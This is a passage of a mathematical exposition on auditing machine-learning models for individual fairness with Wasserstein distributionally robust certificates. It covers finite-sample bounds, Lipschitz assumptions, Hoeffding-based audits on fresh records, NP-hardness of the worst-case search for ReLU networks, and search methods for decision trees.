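The term with $\mathfrak C$ measures the complexity of the class. Let $\mathcal N(r)$ be the smallest number of models needed so that each model in the class can be matched to one of them whose loss differs from its own by at most $r$ on every possible record. Then $\mathfrak C$ is the integral of $\sqrt{\ln\mathcal N(r)}$ over all $r>0$. It is zero for a single model and grows with the variety of the class. The next term increases as the budget $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The term with $\kappa$ comes from error in the fair metric and is the only one that more audit records do not reduce. The last term accounts for the chance of drawing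 an unrepresentative sample.

Proposition 3.3 extends the result to the fairness gap, with an error of at most $2\Delta_N$. As printed, it limits only how far the sample's gap can exceed the population's. An auditor needs the reverse bound, so that a small gap on the sample rules out a large one in the population. The reverse bound also holds, because Proposition 3.1 bounds the absolute difference. The factor of 2 is larger than necessary. The second $\Delta_N$ allows for the error in the ordinary average loss, which involves neither the budget nor the metric, so only the complexity and confidence terms need doubling.

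Proposition 3.2 concerns training. If some model in the class has a population worst-case risk of at most $\delta^*$, then the model with the lowest worst-case risk on the sample has a population fairness gap of at most $\delta^*+2\Delta_N$. The first model's worst-case risk on the sample is at most $\delta^*+\Delta_N$. The minimiser's is no higher, and its worst-case risk on the population is at most $\Delta_N$ above its worst-case risk on the sample. The argument needs the exact minimiser, which gradient-based training of a neural network may not reach. It also needs a model in the class that is both fair and accurate.

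### How the proof works

Leave the metric error aside for a moment. By the dual form, the sample's worst-case risk equals $\lambda_N\varepsilon$ plus the sample average of $\phi_{\lambda_N}$, where $\lambda_N$ is the best multiplier for the sample. The same multiplier gives an upper bound for the population, since every multiplier does. Subtracting one from the other cancels $\lambda_N\varepsilon$ and leaves

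$$R_*(\varepsilon)-R(\varepsilon)\le \mathbb E_{P_*}[\phi_{\lambda_N}]-\mathbb E_{P_N}[\phi_{\lambda_N}].$$

Repeating the same steps with the multiplier that is best for the population bounds the difference in the other direction. This reduces the problem from comparing two searches over infinitely many distributions to comparing two averages of one function.

If that function were fixed in advance, the law of large numbers would finish the proof. But $\lambda_N$ depends on the sample, and so does the model if the same records trained it. Yurochkin and colleagues therefore bound the difference for all models and all plausible multipliers together, and for this they need a cap on $\lambda$. The best multiplier is the slope of the worst-case risk as a function of the budget. This function is concave, so its slope at $\varepsilon$ is at most its average slope from 0 to $\varepsilon$, which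 is the fairness gap divided by $\varepsilon$. Under the second assumption, the gap is at most $L_\ell\sqrt\varepsilon$, for the same reason as under the pairwise rule, so the multiplier is at most $L_\ell/\sqrt\varepsilon$. (Yurochkin and colleagues reach the same cap by algebra, with a lemma from earlier work by Lee and Raginsky.)

Replacing the auditor's cost with the true one changes the penalty in $\phi_\lambda$ by at most $\lambda\kappa D^2$. Setting $\lambda$ to its cap gives the metric term, $L_\ell\kappa D^2/\sqrt\varepsilon$.

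The remaining step is to bound the difference between population and sample averages for a whole family of functions $\phi_\lambda$ at once, one for each model and multiplier, using Rademacher complexity. Each record gets a random sign, plus or minus one, and each function's values are multiplied by those signs and averaged. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of the largest such average over the family. A family that can fit random signs well can also fit the noise in a sample. The largest difference between population and sample averages is, in expectation, at most twice the Rademacher complexity. Replacing one record changes this largest difference by at most $M/N$, so it is rarely far from its expectation, which gives the confidence term.

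To bound the Rademacher complexity, Yurochkin and colleagues cover the models with one grid and the multipliers between 0 and $L_\ell/\sqrt\varepsilon$ with another. Changing the multiplier by some amount changes $\phi_\lambda$ by at most $D^2$ times that amount. Dudley's entropy integral, a standard result, then adds up the sizes of the grids at every level of fineness. Its constant is 12. Sharing the allowed error between the two grids doubles it, and the factor of 2 for Rademacher complexity doubles it again, giving the 48. The complexity term thus accounts for choosing the model from the data, and the budget term accounts for choosing the multiplier the same way.

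### The bound with numbers in it

Yurochkin and colleagues tested their training method with a budget of 0.001 on the Adult data, which hold 45,222 usable records of people's jobs, education and income. The table shows what the theorem gives for a sample of that size if $L_\ell$, $D$ and $M$ are all 1 and the failure probability $t$ is 0.05.

| Source of error | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Model complexity | $48\,\mathfrak C/\sqrt N$ | $0.23\,\mathfrak C$ |
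| Budget | $48/\sqrt{N\varepsilon}$ | 7.1 |
| Fair metric | $\kappa/\sqrt\varepsilon$ | $31.6\,\kappa$ |
| Confidence | $\sqrt{\ln(2/t)/2N}$ | 0.006 |

Two worst-case risks between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1, so a bound of 7.1 on their difference is uninformative. The budget term falls below 1 only with more than about 2.3 million records. Reducing it to 0.05 requires $N\varepsilon=960^2$, or about 920 million records. A larger budget helps little. Squared distances are at most $D^2=1$, so $\varepsilon=1$ already lets the auditor move everyone anywhere, and even then the term is 0.23.

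The second assumption alone gives a tighter bound than the theorem. It implies that the fairness gap is at most $L_\ell\sqrt\varepsilon$ for both the sample and the population. With the numbers above, this bound is 0.032, so an auditor who knew that $L_\ell$ was 1 could certify it without collecting any data. The budget term falls below $L_\ell\sqrt\varepsilon$ only if the sample has more than $(48D^2/\varepsilon)^2$ people, which is 2.3 billion. The constant $L_\ell$ cancels in this comparison, so the required sample size is the same for a rougher model.

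The true error for a sample of 45,222 may still be tiny, since constants such as 48 come from a proof designed to be general. With an exact metric, quadrupling the sample halves the theorem's bound, however many features each person has, even for a model chosen with the same data. So the gap on the sample converges to the right value as the sample grows, but the theorem gives no usable figure for how far off it is in an audit of realistic size.

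### The experiments on names and incomes

The same paper reports two experiments that measure fairness by other means. On the word-rating task, training with the learned metric cut the gap between male and female names from 5.59 to 0.19, while accuracy fell from about 95 to 94 per cent. Robust training with ordinary Euclidean distance left a gap of 3.88 between typically white and typically Black names, compared with 0.30 for the learned metric. Much of the improvement therefore came from the choice of metric.

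On the Adult data, the task is to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Yurochkin and colleagues made four copies of each test record, one for each combination of two sexes and two racial categories, and counted how often the model made the same prediction for all four. The table also includes the husband-and-wife check described earlier. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for high and low earners. All figures are percentages, averaged over ten splits of the data.

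| Training method | Balanced accuracy | Same answer for husband and wife | Same answer for all sexes and races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9 | 84.8 | 86.5 |
| Sensitive directions removed from the inputs | 82.7 | 86.8 | 100 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5 | 80.7 | 84.1 |
| Yurochkin and colleagues | 78.9 | 93.4 | 98.4 |

Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that a second model cannot recover sex or race from its predictions, more than halved one measure of the gap between men and women. However, its predictions were less consistent across copies of the same individual than those from ordinary training. Yurochkin and colleagues' method was the most consistent for husbands and wives, even though none of the sensitive directions explicitly included those labels. It lost four points of balanced accuracy.

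These scores give an upper bound on one part of the fairness gap. With a loss of 0 or 1, changing only sex and race cannot raise the loss for a person whose four copies all get the same prediction. On the test records, such changes can therefore raise the error by at most 13.5 percentage points for the ordinary model and 1.6 for the fair one. Yurochkin and colleagues do not report the certificate's value for any of these models.

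### What the Lipschitz assumption already assumes

The limit on how fast the loss can change with distance is called a Lipschitz condition. The usual fair metric puts two people at distance zero if they differ only in the sensitive directions. If they also have the same outcome, the condition requires their losses to be equal, whatever the value of $L_\ell$, just as the pairwise rule requires equal outputs at distance zero. For the usual losses on a predicted probability, equal losses mean equal predictions. The theorem therefore applies only to models that already ignore sex, race and whatever else lies in the sensitive directions, which is much of what the auditor set out to certify.

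The Adult experiment shows how much this assumption excludes. Its sensitive directions include the axes for sex and race, so the four copies of a record are all at distance zero from one another. The ordinary network gave them different answers for 13.5 per cent of people, and the network trained for fairness did so for 1.6 per cent. Both violate the assumption, because no finite constant $L_\ell$ allows different answers at distance zero. Only the network whose inputs had the sensitive directions removed passes this check. With the metric used in the experiment, the theorem therefore does not cover the paper's own fair model. *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* (Vargo, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2021) keeps the condition in its version for decision trees, even though a tree's output jumps at every split.

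There is a simple repair, which is to give the sensitive directions a small positive weight $\eta$ instead of zero:

$$d_x(x_1,x_2)^2=(x_1-x_2)^\top(I-P+\eta P)(x_1-x_2).$$

In the example of repayment scores, part-time work and sex, applicants A (7, 0, 0) and B (7, 6, 1) were at distance zero. With $\eta=0.01$, their squared distance is $0.01\times(36+1)=0.37$, so a model may now treat them somewhat differently and still satisfy the assumption.

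The drawback is a larger constant $L_\ell$. Suppose the loss changes by at most $L_0$ per unit of ordinary distance. A unit step along a sensitive direction now has a fair length of only $\sqrt\eta$, so $L_\ell$ may have to be as large as $L_0/\sqrt\eta$. The budget term grows by the same factor, and the sample size needed to offset it grows by a factor of $1/\eta$.

The auditor cannot avoid this by choosing a large $\eta$, because changes that the audit is supposed to make freely would then use more of the budget. If sex is coded as 0 or 1, changing it for everyone uses an amount $\eta$ of the budget, so a budget of 0.001 allows this only if $\eta$ is at most 0.001. At $\eta=0.001$, with $L_0=1$ and the other constants as before, $L_\ell$ is about 32 and the budget term rises from 7.1 to about 226. Reducing that term to 0.05 would require a sample of about 920 billion people.

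### One finished model and fresh records

An auditor who examines a finished model needs a guarantee only for that model, not for a whole class of models. Suppose the audit records are a random sample from the population and played no part in training. Maity and colleagues make the same assumption for their confidence intervals, which are valid in the limit of large samples. A bound that is valid at every sample size can be proved in two steps.

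Fix the model, the metric and one multiplier $\lambda$ before looking at the records. The short proof that every multiplier gives an upper bound works for any starting distribution, so it works for the population:

$$R_*(\varepsilon)\le\lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb E_{P_*}[\phi_\lambda].$$

The only unknown on the right is the population average of $\phi_\lambda$, which is now a fixed function with values between 0 and $M$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of $N$ independent draws of such a function can fall below its true mean. The probability that it falls short by more than $s$ is at most $\exp(-2Ns^2/M^2)$. Setting this equal to $t$ and solving for $s$ gives, with probability at least $1-t$,

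$$R_*(\varepsilon)\le\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\phi_\lambda(x_i,y_i)+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/t)}{2N}}.$$

The last term is 0.012 for losses up to 1, a sample of 10,000 people and $t=0.05$. It falls to 0.006 for a sample the size of the Adult data. A sample of 600 people is enough to keep the term to 0.05, whereas the original theorem required 920 million for its budget term alone.

The bound needs no diameter, complexity measure or Lipschitz condition. It holds even if the model treats people at distance zero differently, because the inner maximisation includes those people and any higher loss among them raises $\phi_\lambda$. The same argument works for the fairness gap. The difference between $\phi_\lambda$ and the person's actual loss also lies between 0 and $M$, so the auditor can average that difference instead and add the same error term without doubling it.

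In the example of ten people, $\lambda=4$ gave an average $\phi_\lambda$ of 0.28 and a bound of 0.36. Ten records are far too few to draw conclusions about a population, since the error term of 0.39 raises the bound to 0.75. If a fresh sample of 10,000 gave the same average, the bound would be 0.372. An auditor who tolerates a worst-case risk of 0.38 could then pass the model for the population, with at most a 5 per cent chance that the bound is wrong.

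To get a tight bound, the auditor can pick $\lambda$ on a separate pilot sample, or fix a list of $k$ multipliers in advance and use whichever gives the lowest bound. With a list, replacing $\ln(1/t)$ with $\ln(k/t)$ keeps the bound valid, because the chance that any of the $k$ bounds fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing.

A short list of multipliers is enough. The best multiplier satisfies $\lambda\varepsilon\le M$, since $\lambda\varepsilon$ never exceeds the fairness gap. With a budget of 0.001 and losses up to 1, about 110 multipliers cover the range from 5 to 1,000 in steps of 5 per cent. Rounding the sample's best multiplier up to the next one on the list raises the bound by at most 5 per cent of the sample's fairness gap, or by 0.005 if the best multiplier is below 5. With 10,000 records, letting the data choose the multiplier from this list for one model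 raises the error term from 0.012 to 0.020, which is still far below the theorem's budget term of 15 for the same sample size.

Hoeffding's inequality can still give a loose bound, because it doesn't account for how much the values vary. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) reports that the inequality was too conservative for fairness guarantees on several datasets. The paper uses Student's t-test instead, and mentions empirical Bernstein bounds, which use the sample variance, as another option. Accounting for variance helps most when only a few people have a misclassified counterpart nearby, so that $\phi_\lambda$ is zero for almost everyone.

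These conditions are easy to break. If the vendor revises the model after seeing the audit results, the next audit needs new records, because the revised model depends on the old ones. The audit also needs new records if the auditor learned the fair metric from the audit sample. An unbounded loss, such as the logarithmic loss, needs a cap before Hoeffding's inequality applies. Underestimates of $\phi_\lambda$ also invalidate the bound, but overestimates leave it valid as long as the same fixed procedure produces them for each person and the auditor caps them at $M$.

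#### When the metric is wrong

Fresh records do not protect against an error in the fair metric. Suppose again that the auditor's cost is within $\kappa D^2$ of the true cost. Any transport plan that costs at most $\varepsilon$ under the true metric costs at most $\varepsilon+\kappa D^2$ under the auditor's. A certificate at the larger budget is therefore valid for the true metric at $\varepsilon$, and the bound rises by $\lambda\kappa D^2$. The original theorem has the same expression, with the cap $L_\ell/\sqrt\varepsilon$ in place of the auditor's multiplier $\lambda$.

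Even a small error in the distance between people can substantially increase the bounds. Suppose there is one sensitive direction, the auditor's estimate of it is off by one degree, and no two inputs are more than 1 apart in ordinary distance. The squared distance between two people can then be wrong by up to the sine of one degree, about 0.017. With $L_\ell=1$ and a budget of 0.001, this error adds 0.55 to the original bound. It adds 0.09 to the bound on fresh records with $\lambda=5$, which is seven times the sampling error for 10,000 people. Reducing this error requires better evidence about which people are comparable, not more audit records.

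### Guarantees from robust optimisation

Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, produced a similar certificate before the fairness version. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017), Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi also add $\lambda\varepsilon$ to the sample average of $\phi_\lambda$. Their error term covers all models in a class, all budgets and all multipliers at once. It depends on the complexity of the class and on two unspecified constants, so an auditor cannot calculate it from the theorem as stated. They concede that their bounds "may be too large" for practical use where security is critical.

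Sinha and colleagues compare the certificate with worst-case losses on test data, for a synthetic problem and for images of handwritten digits. The certificate is very close to those losses near the level of robustness that training achieved, but the plotted certificate leaves out the error term. They also give a version for test examples, which has no error term because it bounds the worst case around the test sample only. For a fixed multiplier, adding Hoeffding's term extends this bound to the population.

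Most later work on finite samples instead studies how large the ball must be for the sample's worst-case risk to exceed the population's *ordinary* loss. The oldest approach makes the ball large enough to contain the population. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explains that with $d$ features, where $d$ is more than 2, the radius can then shrink no faster than $N^{-1/d}$, so with ten features the auditor needs 1,024 times as many records to halve it. Gao proves that a radius of order $1/\sqrt N$ is enough for many losses, up to a remainder of order $1/N$. This result helps someone predict the ordinary performance of a model they train, but in a fairness audit the budget stays fixed as the sample grows, and the auditor wants a bound on the population's worst-case risk.

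*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) still uses the older approach. An algorithm learns the radius from data, but the guarantee holds only if the ball contains the true distribution with high probability. A fair Wasserstein ball rarely meets this condition because it doesn't allow outcomes to change.

Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, come closer to what an auditor needs. They prove that the sample's worst-case risk at one budget is, with high probability, at least the population's worst-case risk at a slightly smaller budget, with nothing added. The fixed-multiplier bound shows how a sampling error can turn into a change of budget. If the sampling error is $s$, then

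$$\lambda\varepsilon+s=\lambda\Big(\varepsilon+\frac s\lambda\Big),$$

so adding $s$ to the bound is the same as raising the budget by $s/\lambda$. With $\lambda=5$ and $s=0.012$, the extra budget is 0.0024. To do this for every model in a class, Azizian and colleagues must keep $\lambda$ away from zero. They therefore exclude budgets near the point where the auditor could move the whole population to the inputs with the highest loss, since the worst-case risk is then just the maximum loss and more budget changes nothing. They also need smooth losses and ordinary squared distance, and they do not give the constants in their required budgets.

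*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) drops the smoothness requirement, allows many other costs and states the constants. The sample's budget must exceed $\alpha/\sqrt N$, where $\alpha$ again contains a factor of 48 and depends on a lower limit for $\lambda$ that is hard to know in general. For a single model with losses up to 1, a failure probability of 0.05 and a lower limit of 1 for $\lambda$, $\alpha$ is about 197, and $\alpha/\sqrt N$ falls below a budget of 0.001 only with more than 39 billion records. Le and Malick list the constants among the limitations of their result. Their theorem also requires a finite transport cost that is zero only between identical points, which rules out both the ban on changing outcomes and a metric that ignores sensitive directions.

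Two other papers relax the assumptions about the loss. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) modifies the usual training objective and obtains a guarantee without requiring Lipschitz or bounded losses. The probability that the guarantee fails falls exponentially with the sample size, as in Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed margin $s$.

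*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) bounds the fairness gap on a sample without requiring a Lipschitz condition or a cost function that comes from a true metric. For each transport cost, Chu takes the largest rise in loss that any one record allows within that cost, then draws the lowest concave curve that never falls below these values. The curve's value at the budget is the bound. In the example of ten people, Ana's loss can rise by 1 at a squared distance of 0.1, so the curve climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1 over that range. At a budget of 0.02, the bound is 0.20 and the true gap is 0.15.

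The curve depends on the most vulnerable person in the sample, so it can miss someone more vulnerable in the population. Hoeffding's inequality does not help here because it applies to averages, and the curve depends on a maximum. To extend the result to the population, Chu uses a transport budget that shrinks only as $N^{-1/d}$, which brings back the dependence on the number of features $d$.

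## When the worst case can be computed

To evaluate the bound for a trained model, the auditor must compute $\phi_\lambda$ for each person. The difficulty of this inner maximisation depends on the type of model and the fair metric.

### Errors that loosen the bound and errors that break it

A badly chosen multiplier makes the bound looser but still valid. If the search stops too early, however, the reported total can fall below the true worst-case risk, in which case it is not a valid certificate.

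In the example of ten people, the worst-case risk at a budget of 0.02 is 0.35. If the search misses Ana's misclassified counterpart, her contribution at $\lambda=5$ falls from 0.5 to 0 and the reported bound falls to 0.30. An auditor with a tolerance of 0.32 then passes a model that should fail. If the search finds no misclassified counterparts, each $\phi_\lambda$ equals the person's actual loss and the lowest total is at $\lambda=0$, so the auditor reports a worst-case risk of 0.20 and a fairness gap of zero. A gradient-based search always fails this way when the loss is 0 or 1, because that loss is flat except where it jumps. Auditors who use gradients need a loss that varies continuously.

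Comparing the certificate with the losses that the search found does not reveal the failure. Let $\hat x_i$ be the input that the search returns for person $i$, and $\hat\varepsilon$ the average cost of these moves. Sinha and colleagues point out that the certificate is exact at the budget $\hat\varepsilon$ if the search is exact. But for any inputs at all,

$$\lambda\hat\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big[\ell(h(\hat x_i),y_i)-\lambda\,d_x(\hat x_i,x_i)^2\big]=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(h(\hat x_i),y_i),$$

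because the penalties cancel. The two sides agree however poor the search was. What the inputs $\hat x_i$ do prove is a lower bound, namely that $R(\hat\varepsilon)$ is at least the average on the right.

The shortfall can be large. *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) compares two attacks on an image classifier that labels 93.7 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Both attacks had the same limit on the average squared change to the images. The attack from *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) cut the accuracy to 58.7 per cent, and the 2025 attack cut it to 46.5 per cent. An auditor who trusted the weaker attack would have understated the worst-case error by at least 12 percentage points.

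#### The gradient search of 2020

Yurochkin and colleagues used a gradient search with a fixed number of steps. On the Adult data, with a budget of 0.001, the search takes 50 steps along the sensitive directions only, at a learning rate of 10, and then 40 steps in all directions at a rate of 0.0001. In the word-rating task it takes 10 steps of each kind, at rates of 0.1 and 0.01. The optimiser, Adam, moves each coordinate by roughly the learning rate per step. On the Adult data, the search can thus move a person hundreds of units along a sensitive direction, far beyond any real applicant, but its last 40 steps change each feature by only about 0.004. Even if forty features all changed by that much, the person would move only about 0.025. The budget allows everyone to move 0.032, or a few vulnerable people to move much further while the others stay put.

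These settings are for training. Yurochkin and colleagues warn that too low a learning rate along the sensitive directions can stop the method from reducing unfairness, and that too high a rate in the later steps can stop the model from learning its task. An approximate search can work well in training, which needs only inputs that are bad enough to learn from, but a certificate requires the worst input or an upper bound on its value.

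The public software has the same limitation. IBM's `inFairness.auditor.sensr_auditor` module runs as many gradient steps as the user requests and labels the results "worst-case examples". Its audit function returns an average loss ratio and a lower confidence limit, but no upper bound on the worst-case risk. Maity and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining their test statistic at the point a gradient search reaches after a fixed time.

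### Smooth models and small budgets

Sinha and colleagues identified a case in which gradient search provably finds the worst input. Suppose the transport cost is the ordinary squared distance, and the gradient of the loss changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. This number $\beta$ is the loss's smoothness constant. The inner maximisation is then over

$$g(x)=\ell(h(x),y_i)-\lambda\,\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2.$$

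Along any direction, the loss curves upwards by at most $\beta$ and the penalty subtracts a curvature of $2\lambda$. If $2\lambda>\beta$, the function $g$ curves downwards everywhere by at least $\mu=2\lambda-\beta$, a property known as strong concavity. It has a single peak, and gradient ascent approaches that peak at a geometric rate. (Sinha and colleagues state the condition as $\lambda>\beta$, because they assume only that the cost has a curvature of at least 1.)

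Strong concavity also makes it safe to stop early. At any input $\hat x$,

$$\phi_\lambda(x_i,y_i)\le g(\hat x)+\frac{\lVert\nabla g(\hat x)\rVert^2}{2\mu}.$$

The auditor can stop the search wherever the gradient is small and add the last term, which gives a sound bound.

Take a logistic regression whose predicted probability of repayment changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and let the loss be the absolute difference between that probability and the outcome. Its weight vector has length 4, and $\beta$ works out at about 1.54, so any multiplier above 0.77 meets the condition. At $\lambda=5$, $\mu$ is about 8.5. If the search stops where the gradient has length 0.1, the auditor has to add only 0.0006. (A logistic regression doesn't really need this method, since its loss depends on a single weighted sum of the features. A network offers no such shortcut.)

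The condition sets a minimum for the multiplier, so it suits small budgets. The best multiplier is the slope of the worst-case risk as a function of the budget, and that slope falls as the budget grows. Once the slope drops below the minimum, the auditor must use a multiplier that is too high. The example of the ten people roughly illustrates the effect, although its 0-1 loss is not smooth. With a minimum of 10, the bound at a budget of 0.01 is 0.30, which is exact. At a budget of 0.07, the bound is still valid but too loose to be useful, because it is 0.90 while the true worst-case risk is 0.50.

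Sinha and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits shows how quickly this range can end. Their network used exponential linear units, which have no kinks. With a multiplier of about 0.37, $g$ was strongly concave for 98 per cent of the training images. When they halved the multiplier, strong concavity failed for more than 10 per cent of the images. They describe their method as a heuristic for large budgets. Their check is also approximate, because it measures the curvature at each image and not along the path the search might take. A certificate needs a value of $\beta$ that holds over the whole region of allowed inputs.

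### Why a fair metric breaks the condition

The fair metric ignores the sensitive directions, so its penalty is flat along them. With this metric, the curvature of $g$ along a direction $v$ of length 1 is

$$v^\top\nabla^2\ell\,v-2\lambda\,v^\top(I-P)\,v.$$

If $v$ is a sensitive direction, $(I-P)v$ is zero, so raising the multiplier $\lambda$ does not change the curvature along $v$, and $g$ is concave along $v$ only if the loss is. Losses are never negative, and a function that is concave and never negative along an entire line must be constant on it. If inputs can take any value along $v$, the condition therefore holds only for a model whose loss does not change along $v$. If inputs are limited to a range, the loss can vary along $v$, but it must still be concave across that range, which ordinary training does not ensure.

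Suppose applicant A has a repayment score of 7, no years of part-time work, and a repaid loan. Her loss is 0.10 at zero years of part-time work, 0.30 at one year, 0.20 at three and 0.80 at six, and it rises and falls smoothly in between. Years of part-time work are a sensitive direction, so all these points are at distance zero from her. Gradient ascent from zero years climbs to the small peak at one year and stops. It returns 0.30 when the true value is at least 0.80, and no choice of $\lambda$ changes this.

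Sinha and colleagues assume a transport cost with positive curvature in every direction, so their theory excludes such metrics. A cost based on the largest change to any single feature also lacks curvature in some directions, and they used a heuristic for it.

One possible remedy is the repair that rescued the Lipschitz assumption, which gives the sensitive directions a small weight $\eta$. The penalty's curvature along them becomes $2\lambda\eta$, so the auditor needs $\lambda>\beta/(2\eta)$. But the budget must still be large enough to change everyone's sex, coded 0 or 1, which requires $\eta\le\varepsilon$. Together these give

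$$\lambda\varepsilon>\frac{\beta\varepsilon}{2\eta}\ge\frac\beta2.$$

For the logistic regression above, $\lambda\varepsilon$ alone exceeds 0.77 at every budget. If the ordinary average loss is 0.20, the bound exceeds 0.97, which is close to the loss's upper limit of 1.

#### Searching the sensitive directions exhaustively

A better remedy is to handle the sensitive coordinates separately. Once the auditor fixes them, the penalty has full curvature in all remaining directions, and gradient ascent finds the maximum if $2\lambda>\beta$. The auditor can therefore solve one concave maximization for each setting of the sensitive coordinates and keep the highest value.

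On the Adult data, Yurochkin and colleagues use three sensitive directions: the sex axis, the race axis, and a direction learned from a classifier that predicts sex. Sex and race take two values each, giving four combinations. Suppose the plausible range along the learned direction is 10 units wide, and the auditor divides it into 1,000 intervals and tries the midpoint of each. That requires 4,000 concave searches per person, or about 181 million for all 45,222 people, which is a lot of computation but feasible for a small network. The worst setting is at most 0.005 from a midpoint. If the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of ordinary distance, adding 0.005 to each person's value makes the result sound.

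The number of searches grows exponentially with the number of continuous sensitive directions. For the word-rating task, Yurochkin and colleagues learned 50 sensitive directions from the list of baby names. Trying only two values along each direction would take $2^{50}$ searches per word, or about a million billion.

### ReLU networks and NP-hardness

Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0,s)$ for an input $s$. The slope jumps at zero, so the loss generally has no finite smoothness constant, and the condition can fail even for ordinary distance. Sinha and colleagues state the stronger result that the inner maximisation for ReLU networks is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

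We can prove such a result by showing that a ReLU network can encode a problem already known to be hard. A convenient choice is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies $m$ clauses, each of the form "a or b or not c". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true.

1. For each clause, one ReLU computes $1-\max(0,\,1-(a+b+1-c))$. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false.
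2. For each variable $x$, two ReLUs compute $\max(0,2x-1)+\max(0,1-2x)$, which is $|2x-1|$. This equals 1 only if $x$ is 0 or 1, so it rewards definite answers.
3. The network outputs the sum of all these terms. The sum is at most $m+n$, and it reaches that value only when the inputs spell out an assignment that satisfies every clause.

Let the loss equal the output, and start the search from a person whose inputs are all one half. Every assignment of zeros and ones is at the same squared distance from this person, $n/4$. If $\lambda$ is below 2, moving an input to 0 or 1 adds more through step 2 than the penalty subtracts. So $\phi_\lambda$ equals $m+n-\lambda n/4$ if the formula has a solution, and is smaller otherwise. Computing $\phi_\lambda$ exactly would therefore solve 3-SAT. For larger multipliers, the same argument works after giving the terms in step 2 more weight. A fair metric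 does not make the problem easier in general, because if all the inputs lie in sensitive directions, the penalty disappears and the argument holds for every $\lambda$.

The result implies that no polynomial-time method can compute $\phi_\lambda$ exactly for every ReLU network unless P equals NP, which is an open question. A fast method could still exist for computing it exactly on a particular bank's network, or for computing upper bounds somewhat above the exact value.

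Nor does it mean that an exact search must take exponential time. That stronger belief was usually based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI released a machine-checked refutation of the hypothesis in October 2026, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes that refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not directly speed up an audit, because the construction above turns formulas into networks, while an auditor would have to turn a network into a formula of manageable size.

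Sinha and colleagues conclude that smooth networks may be preferable when someone wants a guarantee. A developer can follow that advice when choosing a network, but an employer auditing a finished ReLU network has to look for upper bounds on the worst-case risk instead.

### Decision trees and a search among observed inputs

A decision tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income exceeds $40,000, and gives everyone who reaches the same leaf the same output. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to reduce the errors of those before it. Either model's output is constant within each region of the input space and jumps at the boundaries, so gradients don't help find the worst case.

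Vargo and colleagues avoid gradients by searching only among inputs that occur in the data. Person $j$ may take on the features of any person $i$ in the sample, including someone with the opposite outcome, but keeps her own outcome $y_j$. Let $\Pi_{ij}$ be the weight that moves from person $j$ to the features of person $i$. The auditor then solves

$$\max_{\Pi\ge0}\ \sum_{i,j}\ell(h(x_i),y_j)\,\Pi_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\Pi_{ij}=\frac1N\ \text{for each }j,\qquad\sum_{i,j}d_x(x_i,x_j)^2\,\Pi_{ij}\le\varepsilon.$$

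The objective and constraints are all linear in $\Pi$, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. The model can be a black box, since the program needs only its output for each of the $N$ people. But the program is hard to solve for large datasets because it has $N^2$ variables, or about two billion for the full Adult data. Vargo and colleagues note that with around 40,000 people, a single table of pairwise costs takes more than 10 gigabytes of memory.

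The dual has only one variable:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\max_i\big[\ell(h(x_i),y_j)-\lambda\,d_x(x_i,x_j)^2\big]\Big\}.$$

The inner maximisation is now a comparison of $N$ numbers, so it can't get stuck at a local maximum. (Vargo and colleagues' appendix prints this formula with two signs reversed, but their algorithm uses the correct signs.) Their method draws random batches of people and adjusts $\lambda$ after each one, so the work per step grows only in proportion to $N$. Training also requires the transport plan, which takes on the order of $N^2$ operations to recover, or fewer if the program stores a short list of each person's nearest neighbours. The plan they recover is approximate because it moves all of a person's probability mass to one point, while the worst case may have to split it. A certificate needs only the value of the dual, so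 it doesn't require recovering the plan.

#### What the restricted search misses

The linear program considers only some of the populations in the ball, so its answer cannot exceed the worst-case risk $R(\varepsilon)$ and may be well below it. In the example of ten people, suppose Ben's misclassified counterpart has the features of someone in the sample, but Ana's does not. The program uses the whole budget of 0.02 on Ben and returns 0.30, although the worst-case risk is 0.35. Vargo and colleagues acknowledge that if a model treats two similar regions differently and the data cover only one of them, their search will not detect the difference.

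They justify the certificate with a theorem about large samples. It says that the restricted worst-case risk differs from the population's by at most a quantity of order

$$N^{-1/(2d)}\,L_\ell\Big(1+\frac{2D}{\sqrt\varepsilon}\Big)+\frac1{\sqrt N},$$

where $L_\ell$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and $D$ the diameter of the input space, as in the theorem for smooth models. The number $d$ comes from a coverage assumption, under which every ball of radius $r<1$ in the fair metric contains at least a share $\rho r^d$ of the population, for some constant $\rho>0$. Vargo and colleagues compare this to the aim behind the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of face images assembled to represent both sexes and a range of skin types.

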